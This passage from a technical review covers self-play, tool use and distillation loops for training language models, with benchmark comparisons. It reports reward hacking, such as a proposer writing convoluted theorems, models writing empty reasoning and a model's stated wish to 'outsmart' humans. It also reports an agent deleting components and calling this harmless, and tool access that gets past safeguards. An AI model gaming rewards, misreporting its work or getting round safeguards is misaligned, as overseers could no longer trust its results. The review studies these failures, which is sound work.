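These gains are substantial for models that saw no human-written training problems, but the models probably had much of the ability already, and self-play seems to have sharpened it more than it added new knowledge. In SPIRAL, training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, although the three-card game involves little mathematics. Absolute Zero trained only on code, yet its coder model's mathematics average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%.

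The changing opponent still mattered in SPIRAL. Training against fixed opponents failed because the model learned to exploit their static strategies. Supervised training on 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7%, well below self-play.

For software, *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) trains one model to plant bugs and repair them, and turns its failed repairs into further bugs. This worked better than training only on repairs of bugs from earlier rounds. *SWE-growth* (2026) uses separate models for the two jobs and has a frozen teacher attempt each repair within a matched budget. If the teacher repairs a bug that the student could not, the bug is at least known to be repairable. The method also uses real resolved issues to train the model that plants bugs, so it relies on some data from outside self-play.

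### Comparisons at large k

Chae and colleagues compared the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero coder models with their base models on code and AIME problems. The trained models did better at small k and the base models at large k, as Yue and colleagues had found for ordinary RLVR, but the base models' lead was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues take this as a sign that self-play preserves more of the base model's range, though a test too small to detect a loss would give the same result. They also cite Liang and colleagues, who report gains even at large k from a method that rewrites existing problems.

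Chae and colleagues add a proof, based on the work of Wu and colleagues, that Absolute Zero cannot leave the base model's support, the set of responses with nonzero probability. In its strict form the proof rules out nothing, since that set includes every response. A looser form limits how much the total probability of rare responses can grow in one step, but this growth compounds over steps. If the limit were a factor of 1.2, fifty steps could raise a response's probability from 1 in a million to about 1 in 110. The proof also treats each prompt separately, whereas self-play relies on practice at one task to change the model's responses to others.

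Bailey and colleagues provide the best evidence of expansion. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Lean prover already trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and gave it 3,323 theorems to prove. In each round, the solver attempted every theorem eight times. For each theorem still unproved, a second copy of the model, the Conjecturer, wrote a simpler related theorem for practice. A third copy, the Guide, scored the simpler theorem for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward was this score multiplied by a learnability reward.

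The self-play method proved more theorems than either the best reinforcement-learning baseline tested or repeated sampling. Based on curves fitted to the runs, its share of theorems proved would eventually be 7% higher than the baseline's. In 8 million attempts, self-play proved about 130 (almost 10%) of the 1,346 theorems that the baseline never proved in 4 million attempts.

That last comparison overstates the advantage of self-play, which had twice the budget. A second run of almost any method would prove some theorems that the first had missed. The overall lead is therefore more convincing, but it is based on a cumulative count. A theorem proved once still counts if the model later loses the ability to prove it, so the count would not show the losses that Wu and colleagues measured. The 7-billion-parameter model also overtook a related 671-billion-parameter model, but only after 200 rounds,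 or about 1,600 attempts per theorem, compared with four attempts by the larger model.

### Why the loops stall

Self-play often stops helping early, although in principle it could continue indefinitely by setting harder tasks as the solver improves. In R-Zero, the 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose from 42.6% to 48.1% in the first iteration and to 49.1% by the third, then fell to 46.5% in the fourth. The 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one iteration.

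R-Zero has no outside verifier. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct, and s is the share of attempts that agree with it. This amplifies the solver's existing tendencies. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the solver attempts it nine times. The majority answer is right 73% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, but only 27% of the time if each has a 40% chance. The proposer's reward is highest when half the attempts agree, so training pushes it towards questions on which the majority answer is unreliable. VentureBeat reports that, judged against a stronger model, the accuracy of these labels fell from 79% in the first iteration to 63% in the third.

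A loss of variety is another cause. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the R-Zero proposer's questions stopped diversifying early, at about the time the solver stopped improving. Standard measures of variety in wording did not detect this change in the questions.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, distinguish the reward from the gate that decides which tasks enter training. A strict gate kept training stable with every reward they tried, even one based only on agreement among the solver's own answers, but no reward kept it stable without the gate. When the solver's reward depended on self-agreement, giving the proposer access to correct answers made training collapse faster, because the solver converged most quickly on consistent but wrong answers when the tasks were clean.

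Self-play can train stably and still teach the solver little. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the Conjecturer produced more solvable theorems, but they helped the solver less. Over 80% eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The Conjecturer had learned to exploit the learnability reward by writing convoluted problems that were suitably difficult but taught the solver little. Lean, which checked the proofs, could not check whether a theorem was worth proving. The Guide prevented this drift but raised the fitted ceiling only from 65.5% to 67.1%.

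Self-play did no better than the baseline when both the Guide and the link to unproved theorems were removed. Freezing the Conjecturer prevented its exploit, but the solver soon mastered the problems the frozen Conjecturer could generate.

Entropy collapse can also stop the loop. With a GRPO-like algorithm, the solver in Bailey and colleagues' experiment became so predictable that it solved most problems either every time or never. The Conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it had no signal to learn from. Entropy stayed stable when the solver was trained only on its successful attempts at problems it solved at most half the time.

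### Whether a closed loop can add information

A common objection is that self-play cannot teach a model anything new, because the tasks and answers all come from the model's own weights and some random numbers. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) gives SPIN as an example of such a limit. SPIN, an early method that trains a model against its previous version, provably converges to the distribution of the data it started with.

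One reply is that a verifier adds information from outside the model. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, when the solver succeeds half the time. It carries 0.08 bits if the solver succeeds 1 time in 100, and none if the result is certain. The learnability reward thus steers the proposer away from tasks the solver is certain to pass or certain to fail.

A model can also learn from computation. A program and its input determine the output, but a model that cannot work out the output itself learns something when Python runs the program. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) makes the same point about "bounded observers", meaning learners with limited computing power, and argues that self-play keeps improving a model only while the loop supplies information that such a learner can absorb.

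A model can sometimes supply the extra computation itself by writing out its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) had a 300-million-parameter model work through additions step by step and then learn to give the sums directly. The written steps played much the same part as search in AlphaZero. The model began teaching itself after 8-digit numbers and reached 24-digit numbers, which it could add with 98% accuracy without written steps. Training failed at 25 digits.

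The objection is therefore strongest for facts about the world, which neither Lean nor longer reasoning can supply. *Dr. Zero* (2026) avoids it by training its proposer and solver with an external search environment, though still without human-written questions.

### Unintended behaviour

Several of the unwanted behaviours involve doing less work. Without separate reward averages for the two players, the models in SPIRAL began writing empty reasoning traces after about 200 steps. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), both players in a word game came to win while communicating less. In the software self-play study, plain instructions to plant bugs led to superficial one-line changes.

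Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with Absolute Zero wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and say that such systems still need oversight. They saw several concerning passages like this, but without a count of similar passages from the model before self-play training, we can't tell whether self-play caused them. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) notes more generally that closed-loop training can weaken a model's safety.

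Absolute Zero also lets the model influence which programs the training system runs. The list of banned packages guards against programs that could damage that system. The proposer's reward formula depends on the difficulty of a task and not on what its program does. This implies that if a harmful program got past the list, the proposer would earn the usual reward whenever the solver succeeded on some attempts but not all.

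## Tool use

Entropy bonuses, novelty rewards and most self-play get their variety from tokens the policy writes, whereas tools add text from outside the policy. When a model calls a search engine or a Python interpreter, the system pauses generation, runs the call and adds the result to the context. The model then generates its next tokens based partly on that result, which may contain facts it had almost no chance of writing unaided.

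A rollout now alternates between actions a, the tokens the model writes, and observations o, the text the tool returns. If h is everything in the context so far, the probability of a whole rollout τ is

$$P(\tau)=\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\;E(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

where π is the policy and E the environment. Training changes only π. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, for example, leave tool output out of the update, so their coding model learns which commands to write but not how to imitate the replies. A reply that π would write once in a million tries can be certain under E, provided the model makes the right call.

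### A search that depends on an earlier search

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. Suppose each search returns one paragraph. The film's paragraph names the director, and the director's own paragraph gives the nationality. The model has to search for the film, read the director's name and then search for that name. If it could guess the name only 1 time in 1,000, 64 attempts with one search each would have a 6% chance of including the right query. With two searches, a single attempt succeeds whenever the model copies the name correctly.

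Real questions are easier to answer by luck. A model that has read only the film's paragraph can still guess the nationality, and if 1 guess in 10 is right, 64 attempts will almost certainly include a correct one. Zhai and colleagues tested 100 two-step questions like this. In 64 attempts per question, the base model answered 3 correctly at least once with no searches, 67 with one search, and 77 with five. Each question came with only ten paragraphs to search, two of them relevant, so even a vague query had a fair chance of finding the right one.

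### What the tool adds before training

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) offer a formal proof that tools enlarge a model's effective support. They argue that, for some threshold ε and some family of problems, the effective support of a language model paired with a tool strictly contains that of a text-only model.

The proof has two halves. The system can produce any text-only response by never calling the tool. To show that it can also do more, Lin and Xu imagine a random oracle, which returns m random bits for each new input and repeats them whenever that input recurs. A model without access to the oracle can only guess the bits. If y\* is a correct response that includes them, then

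$$q_{\text{text}}(y^*\mid x)=2^{-m}\,p_{\text{tool}}(y^*\mid x)$$

With 20 bits, the text-only model is about a million times less likely than the tool-using model to produce the response y\*. Any threshold between the two probabilities places y\* in only the tool-using model's effective support.

The equation assumes that the language model is the same on both sides and that no amount of reasoning can predict the tool's output. The second assumption fits a search result or the contents of an unseen file better than a calculation in Python, which a model could in principle work through in text. The first half of the proof also has a gap, because it shows only that text-only responses keep some probability, while the theorem requires them to stay above ε. They do stay above ε if the language model is unchanged and the response contains no tool call. But prompting or training a model to use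 a tool changes it, and some text-only solutions may then drop below ε.

For calculations, Lin and Xu instead base their argument on response length. A loop that checks 10 million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of code. Writing out every check would take at least 10 million tokens, and their experiments cap a response at 16,384. For any cap, some problem is large enough that writing out every check would exceed it. The argument applies to one strategy at a time, since a model that finds a formula might answer the same question in a few lines.

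Both arguments compare a model that has a tool with one that lacks it, and neither involves training. Effective support therefore grows as soon as a developer connects the interpreter. Reinforcement learning then works on the model's actions much as it does on text, and a sequence of tool calls that the model never samples still earns no reward. To find out whether training adds anything beyond the tool, researchers have to give the tool to both the base model and the trained one.

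### Separating the tool from the training

The main experiment in Lin and Xu changes both training and tool access at once. They trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO on 10,000 mathematics problems, with access to Python, and compared it with the original model without Python. On 512 of the hardest problems from a competition benchmark, the trained model solved 82.0% within 256 tries and the original solved 68.4%. The trained model gained 15.4% of the problems, which the original had not solved, and lost 1.8%, which only the original had solved. Every text-only model that Wu and colleagues examined lost more than it gained. The trained model also led by about nine points on problems poorly suited to computation. The original model might have solved many of the problems that only the trained model solved if it had been able to run code.

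*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) varies the tool and the training separately on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The reinforcement-learning algorithm, RLOO, compares responses to the same prompt, as GRPO does.

| Training and number of tries | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1 try | 26.4% | 35.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 try | 50.6% | 56.6% |
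| Reinforcement learning, 16 tries | 66.6% | 74.0% |

On one try, reinforcement learning improved results more than the tool did. As the number of tries rose, reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised training shrank, while the tool's advantage grew slightly, from 6.0 points to 7.4. This fits the idea that the tool lets the model solve new problems, while reinforcement learning mostly makes it more reliable on problems it can already solve, but 16 tries are too few to confirm it.

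Using a tool more often does not necessarily improve a model's answers. Lin and Xu found that their model tended to finish most of its reasoning before running any code, so they added a small bonus for running code early to the advantages of correct responses. The first call moved from around token 4,000 to around token 1,000, and the number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but average accuracy on the 2025 AIME did not measurably change. When they put a similar bonus into the reward instead, training collapsed because normalisation magnified small differences in timing, as it can magnify small differences in novelty bonuses.

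### Interaction depth

Zhai and colleagues give the tool to both models and also measure interaction depth, the number of times a model may use the tool in one attempt. PASS@(k,T) is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use the tool up to T times. It is estimated with the pass@k formula, where c is now the number of correct attempts at depth T, so with T at zero it is ordinary pass@k. The measure separates the effect of more attempts from the effect of more interaction with the environment. They prove that it cannot fall as T rises, on the grounds that a model can leave its extra turns unused. In practice the model does use them, sometimes badly. On questions that compare two things, the base model's single-try accuracy fell from 31.6% with up to two searches to 18.6% with up to five.

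The experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Half of the 200 training problems were comparison questions, which need two independent searches, and half were "bridge" questions, in which the second search depends on the first. One copy of the model was trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matched exactly. Another copy was trained to imitate 200 worked searches, which the researchers built from the benchmark's notes on where the evidence was. Each model then attempted 100 test problems of each type 64 times each, including mathematics problems with no tool. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once, with up to five searches where the tool was available.

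| Test problems | Base model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 (gained 3, lost 3) | 89 (gained 5, lost 0) |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 (gained 5, lost 1) | 85 (gained 5, lost 2) |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 (gained 5, lost 1) | 73 (gained 3, lost 7) |

On bridge questions, the reinforcement-learning model scored slightly lower than the base model on one try, at 33.5% against 36.3%. It pulled ahead at about four tries and led by four percentage points at 64 tries. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in text-only training. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what a tool-using model can do, specifically on tasks that need sequential searching.

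The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. If training made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would still occur about 22% of the time, by a two-sided sign test. The comparison questions show the same 5 to 1 split, so these results don't link the gain to sequential searching. Pooling the two types gives a split of 10 to 2. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, which is moderate evidence of a gain on search tasks in general. The number of searches allowed doesn't seem to matter much either, since the trained model led on bridge questions by 71 to 67 with one search, the same margin as with five.

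The result also changed during training, with the step 850 checkpoint solving 78 bridge questions, one more than the base model, and the final checkpoint at step 1,000 solving 81. There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning beat supervised training. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the supervised model missed, and missed one that the supervised model solved. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would have about a 2% chance of arising.

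### Reweighting

Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to reweighting, meaning that training made some of the base model's existing strategies more frequent but added few new ones. They measured how well the base model predicted 200 successful rollouts from the trained model. Its perplexity was 2.07 on the search queries and 3.08 on the reasoning, so it predicted the queries better than how the trained model used the results. In all five newly solved bridge questions, the base model had found the linking name in its first search but failed to use it properly. The trained model tended to copy the name into its next query.

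A threshold test can still count reweighting as expansion. A model that fails all 64 attempts at a problem may have a true success rate as high as about 1 in 22, and training could have raised that rate enough to produce a success without adding any new strategy. The trained model's searches were also slightly more varied, averaging 45.5 different query sequences per problem, compared with 40.1 for the base model and 14.7 after supervised training. More variety could explain both the lower accuracy on one try and the higher score on 64. All the tests used a temperature of 0.7, so the base model might close the gap at a higher setting.

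A further run added an exploration bonus of 0.1 for any rollout that retrieved a set of paragraphs no other rollout in the batch had retrieved, whether or not its answer was correct. This model solved 78 bridge questions. It gained four and lost three, a net gain of one, compared with a net gain of four without the bonus. However, a memory conflict on the shared computers interrupted the run at step 700 of 1,000, and the plain run had also reached only 78 by step 850. The comparison therefore gives no good reason to think that the bonus did harm. Zhai and colleagues suggest that it had little to add because the base model already varied its searches widely.

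### Coding agents

Larger tests in 2026 have used agents, i.e. models that work through a task over many tool calls. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained agents still solve more tasks than their base models as the number of attempts grows. The result holds for GRPO, PPO and GiGPO, an algorithm that extracts more detailed feedback from the final outcome, and across several models and tasks, including multi-turn coding, a grid-navigation game and command-line work. This is broader evidence of expansion than one 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool can provide, but it shows a net gain, and trained agents can still fail some problems that their base models solve.

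Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model to repair real software and tested it on 270 issues held out from training. Pass@8, the share of issues solved at least once in eight attempts, rose from 46.7% for the base model to 51.1% after supervised training and 60.7% after reinforcement learning, which is 38 more issues than the base model solved. But eight failures on an issue are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, so many of the 38 may have been well within the base model's reach. Prompting the base model with eight different sets of instructions on how to approach a repair had a similar effect, solving 61.0% of the full set of 500 issues at least once, though the two figures are only roughly comparable because the full set may be easier or harder than the 270. On DeepSWE, a benchmark that asks for new features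 in existing programs, the trained model did not fully solve any task.

The largest model in these tests is Kimi K2.7 Code, with a trillion parameters. Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI trained it on 1,700 tasks from the company's own collections, with no entropy bonus and no KL penalty. Their reward is the share of requested checks that a rollout passes, or zero if the rollout breaks anything that worked before. Because this reward gives partial credit, rollouts in a group can earn different rewards even when none of them completes the task, so the group can still contribute to the update.

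Single-try scores rose on all six of the benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues used. On DeepSWE, the score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% while the typical run shortened from 150 steps to 98, so the improvement did not come from longer interaction. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, the score rose from 0 of 66 to 5 of 66. This is limited evidence of expansion, because each model had only one attempt per task, and a model with an average success rate of 3% would score zero about 13% of the time. The failures on DeepSWE suggest sharpening, since the base model's median failed run already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and training seems to have taught it to complete the remaining work.

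### Actions with real effects

A tool call takes effect immediately, before the verifier has scored the rollout, whereas a text-only rollout has no effect until somebody acts on it. Zhai and colleagues' search tool could only look up paragraphs, but Mehta and colleagues' agent wrote shell commands, which can alter or delete files. Raising the temperature for such an agent makes its commands more random, as well as its wording. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, lists safety constraints among the limits on exploration when agents train with tools in real-world settings.

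One test task required a website's pages to load without the layout shifting, while keeping the visible elements in place. Before the extra training, Kimi K2.7 Code fixed the shifting partly by deleting two components, and judged the deletion harmless in its final review. The trained version kept them. The rule that any breakage earns zero reward can make such deletions rarer, but the penalty comes after the deletion and covers only what the tests check. Mehta and colleagues ran their training in an isolated sandbox, which contains the damage unless the sandbox is breached.

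Lin and Xu's oracle argument also applies to information that a safeguard is meant to keep from the model. A text-only model has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a random six-digit access code. An agent that can open the file containing the code needs only one command, and the base model may already write such commands routinely.

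## Alternating distillation and reinforcement learning

Distillation trains a model to imitate chosen responses, so a single stage can make a response common even if the model almost never wrote it before. Some developers alternate distillation with reinforcement learning. A typical round runs as follows:

1. Sample many responses, often from a copy of the model trained to explore.
2. Keep those that pass a filter, usually the verifier plus some checks on quality.
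3. Train a model to imitate the responses that remain.
4. Run reinforcement learning from this new starting point.

The resulting model can then begin another round.

### Teacher distillation and self-distillation

What the imitation step can add depends on who wrote the responses. A stronger teacher may write solutions that the student would almost never sample. A model's own filtered samples contain nothing it did not sample, and the filter only changes their proportions. If a model solves problem x with probability p(x), and training reproduces the accepted responses perfectly, each accepted response y ends up with probability

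$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{p(x)}$$

If a model is right one time in ten, each correct response thus becomes ten times as likely. The proportions among correct responses stay the same, so a method that produced one in 1,000 of them still does.

*Phantom Gains* (2026) compared training on an external teacher's solutions with training on the model's own filtered samples, using problems where the base model did poorly. Teacher-trained models reached 8 to 11 of these problems in every run, while self-trained models reached 0 to 2. On problems that the base model had failed completely, no self-trained model gave more than one correct answer in 128 samples. Multiplying all success rates by a common factor could explain the self-training results but not the teacher-training results.

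A teacher does not always help, though. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) measured pass@64 on difficult coding problems after fine-tuning. Training on a larger teacher's solutions instead of the model's own raised the score from 5.8% to 13.4% when solutions were sampled independently, but lowered it from 20.1% to 17.8% when they were sampled with GROOT, a method that deliberately samples different strategies. The model's own GROOT solutions therefore worked better than the teacher's independently sampled ones. In a second model family, the larger teacher improved the score with GROOT as well, perhaps because that teacher and student reasoned more alike.

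### From expert iteration to DeepSeek-R1

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Saif Punjwani and Micah Goldblum, 2026) traces the loop back to expert iteration, a 2017 method. In expert iteration, as in AlphaZero, a tree search finds better moves than a neural network would choose, and the network learns to imitate them. Go-Explore (2021) finds high-scoring sequences of actions, then turns them into a reliable policy by imitation. STaR (2022) trains a language model on its own filtered reasoning, without a tree search to improve that reasoning.

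*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes four stages in the training of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on long worked solutions, ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, fine-tuned again on filtered samples from the resulting model, and finished with more reinforcement learning. The second round of fine-tuning used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. It was meant to improve writing, role-play and other general tasks, so it was not mainly a method of exploration.

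*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) adds that the second fine-tuning started from the base model, not from the model that had just gone through reinforcement learning. Only text passed between the stages, so any damage to the trained model's weights was not carried over. The initial worked solutions included output from R1-Zero that human annotators had corrected. The review puts the number of initial solutions in the thousands, while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it at over 100,000. The latter also reports that Alibaba followed the recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models, and Xiaomi for MiMo 7B.

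### Exploration-Distillation

Punjwani and Goldblum use the same separation for exploration. A reward for correct mathematics covers a small part of what a language model knows, so it cannot detect or repair damage that a novelty bonus does elsewhere. Their method, Exploration-Distillation (ExpDis), pays the bonus only to separate copies of the model, called explorers, which nobody deploys. A round has four steps:

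1. Train one or more explorers from the current student using DAPO. A correct response earns 1 plus λ times its novelty (the prediction error of a small network), and a wrong one earns −1. Responses close to the length limit lose up to 1.
2. Keep responses that have the right final answer, finish within the length limit and contain no repetition loops. From these, take only the shortest for each problem, and at most 500 in total.
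3. Fine-tune the student on this set, going through it twice.
4. Train the student with DAPO, with no novelty bonus.

The novelty weight λ falls from 0.75 to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25 over four rounds, and each round uses new problems. The training budget is fixed at 200 explorer steps and 100 student steps, regardless of the number of rounds and explorers. With three explorers and four rounds, each explorer trains for only 16 or 17 steps per round. Every step uses 64 rollouts, for a total of 19,200, the same as 300 steps of DAPO.

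The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, first for one try and then for 64.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.4% / 73.8% | 61.1% / 79.9% | 28.0% / 56.5% |
| DAPO | 45.6% / 74.6% | 62.6% / 81.1% | 29.6% / 60.1% |
| DAPO, four times as long | 47.3% / 76.2% | 63.6% / 82.8% | 30.9% / 62.4% |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1% / 74.4% | 62.2% / 80.8% | 29.2% / 59.2% |
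| ExpDis, one round | 48.9% / 77.8% | 64.7% / 84.5% | 32.2% / 64.6% |
| ExpDis, several rounds | 51.8% / 83.0% | 66.5% / 87.6% | 34.8% / 72.6% |

One round of ExpDis outperformed DAPO on all three models, even though DAPO ran for four times as many steps. Adding the bonus directly to DAPO made it slightly worse at mathematics. It also lowered the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction following to below their starting point, which did not happen with ExpDis. Punjwani and Goldblum describe these losses as modest and suspect that longer runs would make them larger, but they did not test this.

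Both the filter and the final reinforcement learning seem to matter. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-1.7B scored 52.8% on one try after a full round of ExpDis and 49.8% when either part was missing, slightly below DAPO's 50.1%. These differences are weak evidence on their own because they are smaller than the 3.3 points a single AIME problem is worth.

Stronger exploration helped the student only up to a point. With λ at 2, the explorer averaged 23.6 different final answers per AIME problem, compared with 8.9 for the starting model. Each problem has one right answer, so nearly all the extra answers were wrong, and the filter removed them. The student trained on what was left averaged 7.9 different answers. A better measure of variety is the number of approaches a model uses, judged by a classifier that compares solutions. The starting model used about 10 distinct approaches per 100 solutions, DAPO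 slightly fewer and ExpDis about 14.

All three models are small, the training covers only mathematics, and 64 tries are too few to show expansion. For Qwen3-1.7B, going from 32 tries to 64 raised the starting model's score by 3.2 points. If each further doubling added as much, the starting model would reach ExpDis's 83.0% after about 500 tries. Qwen3-4B is more promising, because its starting model gained only about one point from the last doubling and at that rate would need more than 10,000 tries to catch up. Neither extrapolation is reliable, but sampling the starting models a few thousand times would settle much of the question. Alibaba had also distilled both Qwen3 models from larger ones trained with reinforcement learning, so some of what ExpDis brought out may have come from those teachers.

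### Compounding across rounds

Repeated rounds could in principle make a rare behaviour much more common. If a useful behaviour appears once in a million rollouts and every round makes it ten times as likely, it will appear in one rollout in ten after five rounds. But a round can amplify only what its explorers sample, and in four-round ExpDis the explorers share 3,200 rollouts per round.

| Rate of the behaviour | Chance of appearing in 3,200 rollouts |
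|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% |

At this budget, a behaviour that starts at a frequency of 1 in a million will almost certainly never start to become more common, but one that starts at 1 in 1,000 probably will. Two tenfold increases would then take it to 1 in 10. These figures apply only to a behaviour that could appear on any problem.

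Filtering alone cannot produce a tenfold increase every round. Under the self-distillation formula, a model that is right one time in ten gets that increase once, after which nearly all its responses pass the filter and the next round changes almost nothing. Further growth needs harder problems or a selection rule that favours rare responses. ExpDis can favour rare responses because it keeps one response per problem. If a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 responses appears once and gives the only solution to its problem, it makes up at least 1 in 500 of the fine-tuning set, or 20 times its former share. But if the problem also has an ordinary, shorter solution, the filter discards the rare one.

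Filter errors do the most harm on hard problems. Suppose the filter wrongly accepts 2% of incorrect responses. If the model is right one time in ten, about 15% of the fine-tuning set is wrong, but if it is right one time in 1,000, about 95% is wrong. Repeated rounds can also make the model's outputs less varied. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes model collapse, in which repeated training on a model's own outputs makes it forget the original data. Researchers are studying remedies such as mixing real data into every round.

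Measured gains have shrunk from round to round. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) ran a STaR-style loop four times and tracked pass@8. The second round's gain was about a quarter of the first's on easier problems and a little over half on harder ones. The gain shrank in all four runs, though two rounds are a short test. In ExpDis, gains levelled off at about three explorers and four rounds, but the budget was fixed, so adding rounds made each one shorter. The explorers reached about the same diversity of approaches in every round, while the student gradually caught up with them. The loop seems to have passed on more of a fixed range of approaches each round, without widening that range.

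### Building on solutions already found

Gains can also compound if the model stores its solutions and starts later attempts from them. If a good program needs five improvements in a row and the model finds each one in 1 of 100 attempts, it will write the whole program from scratch about once in 10 billion attempts. If it saves its progress after each improvement, it needs about 500 attempts.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) combines this with reinforcement learning on a single problem. In each of 50 steps, the open model gpt-oss-120b writes 512 candidate solutions, most of them by modifying a stored one. The rule for choosing which to modify favours high scores, with a bonus for solutions the model has rarely modified. The training objective gives extra weight to the best results because one excellent solution matters more than a good average.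 A run costs about $500.

The clearest comparison comes from a contest to write a fast program for a graphics processor.

| Method | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Training and reuse | 1,203 |
| Best human entry | 1,371 |
| Reuse without training | 2,061 |
| Training without reuse | 5,274 |
| Neither, with as many attempts | 5,352 |

Reusing stored programs accounts for most of the improvement, and training adds almost nothing without it. Only the two together beat the best human entry. The fixed model fell far short of that result in 25,600 independent attempts, which is better evidence of new behaviour than a comparison at 64 attempts. Because the trained model built on stored programs, the result reflects the whole system and does not show that the model could now write such a program from scratch.

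On a number theory problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, the method lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. But the best of 25,600 independent attempts without training also beat the old record, reaching 0.380906. The method set no record on three other problems (a mathematical inequality, a circle-packing puzzle and a second graphics-processor program).

The method needs a reward that measures small improvements, which a right-or-wrong verifier does not provide. For hard reasoning problems, *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) instead samples the base model many times to collect correct solutions, then gives the model the opening of one and trains it by reinforcement learning to complete the rest. This approach reached the same training reward twice as fast as fine-tuning on the solutions and then running reinforcement learning, even counting the sampling needed to collect them.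 The base model can already produce these solutions if sampled enough times. However, the approach also worked with solutions from a different model family, which can supply what the base model lacks.

### Merging specialists into one model

Several developers now train specialist models separately and distil them into one. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained specialists by fine-tuning and GRPO, then distilled more than ten of them into one student. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this distillation step entirely replaced the previous model's mixed reinforcement learning stage. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline with twelve specialists, and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with five.

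These pipelines use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the response and a teacher scores each token. In the version that NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Ultra, the advantage of a token y after the text s is

$$A=\ln\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid s)-\ln\pi_{\text{student}}(y\mid s)$$

A token gets +0.69 if the teacher gives it twice the probability that the student does, and −0.69 if the teacher gives it half. Each token therefore gets its own signal, whereas GRPO gives the whole rollout one advantage. But only tokens that the student samples get a signal. DeepSeek instead compares the two models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary, so a token can gain probability without being sampled, as long as the student reaches the point where that token would come next. NVIDIA tried similar comparisons and found no improvement.

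*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an actual loop. After the first distillation, NVIDIA trained some new teachers from the improved student and distilled again.

| Benchmark | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command line) | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
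| HLE (expert-level questions) | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The first round added an average of 8.1 points across all eleven benchmarks NVIDIA reports, and the second added 1.2. On command-line work, the student overtook its teacher, possibly because it also learned from the other teachers. On HLE, it closed only about a sixth of the gap with its teacher. NVIDIA attributes this to the student rarely sampling the kind of reasoning that the teacher had learned from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another company's model.

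A short round of ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's data before the on-policy stage narrowed some of these gaps. The student scored 44.4 on BrowseComp with this warm-up and 33.0 without it, but the warm-up made almost no difference on HLE.

*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that merging can also make a model lose some of its existing skills. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA counters this loss by using a frozen copy of the student as the teacher for 10% of the training mix.

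### When the filter passes an exploit

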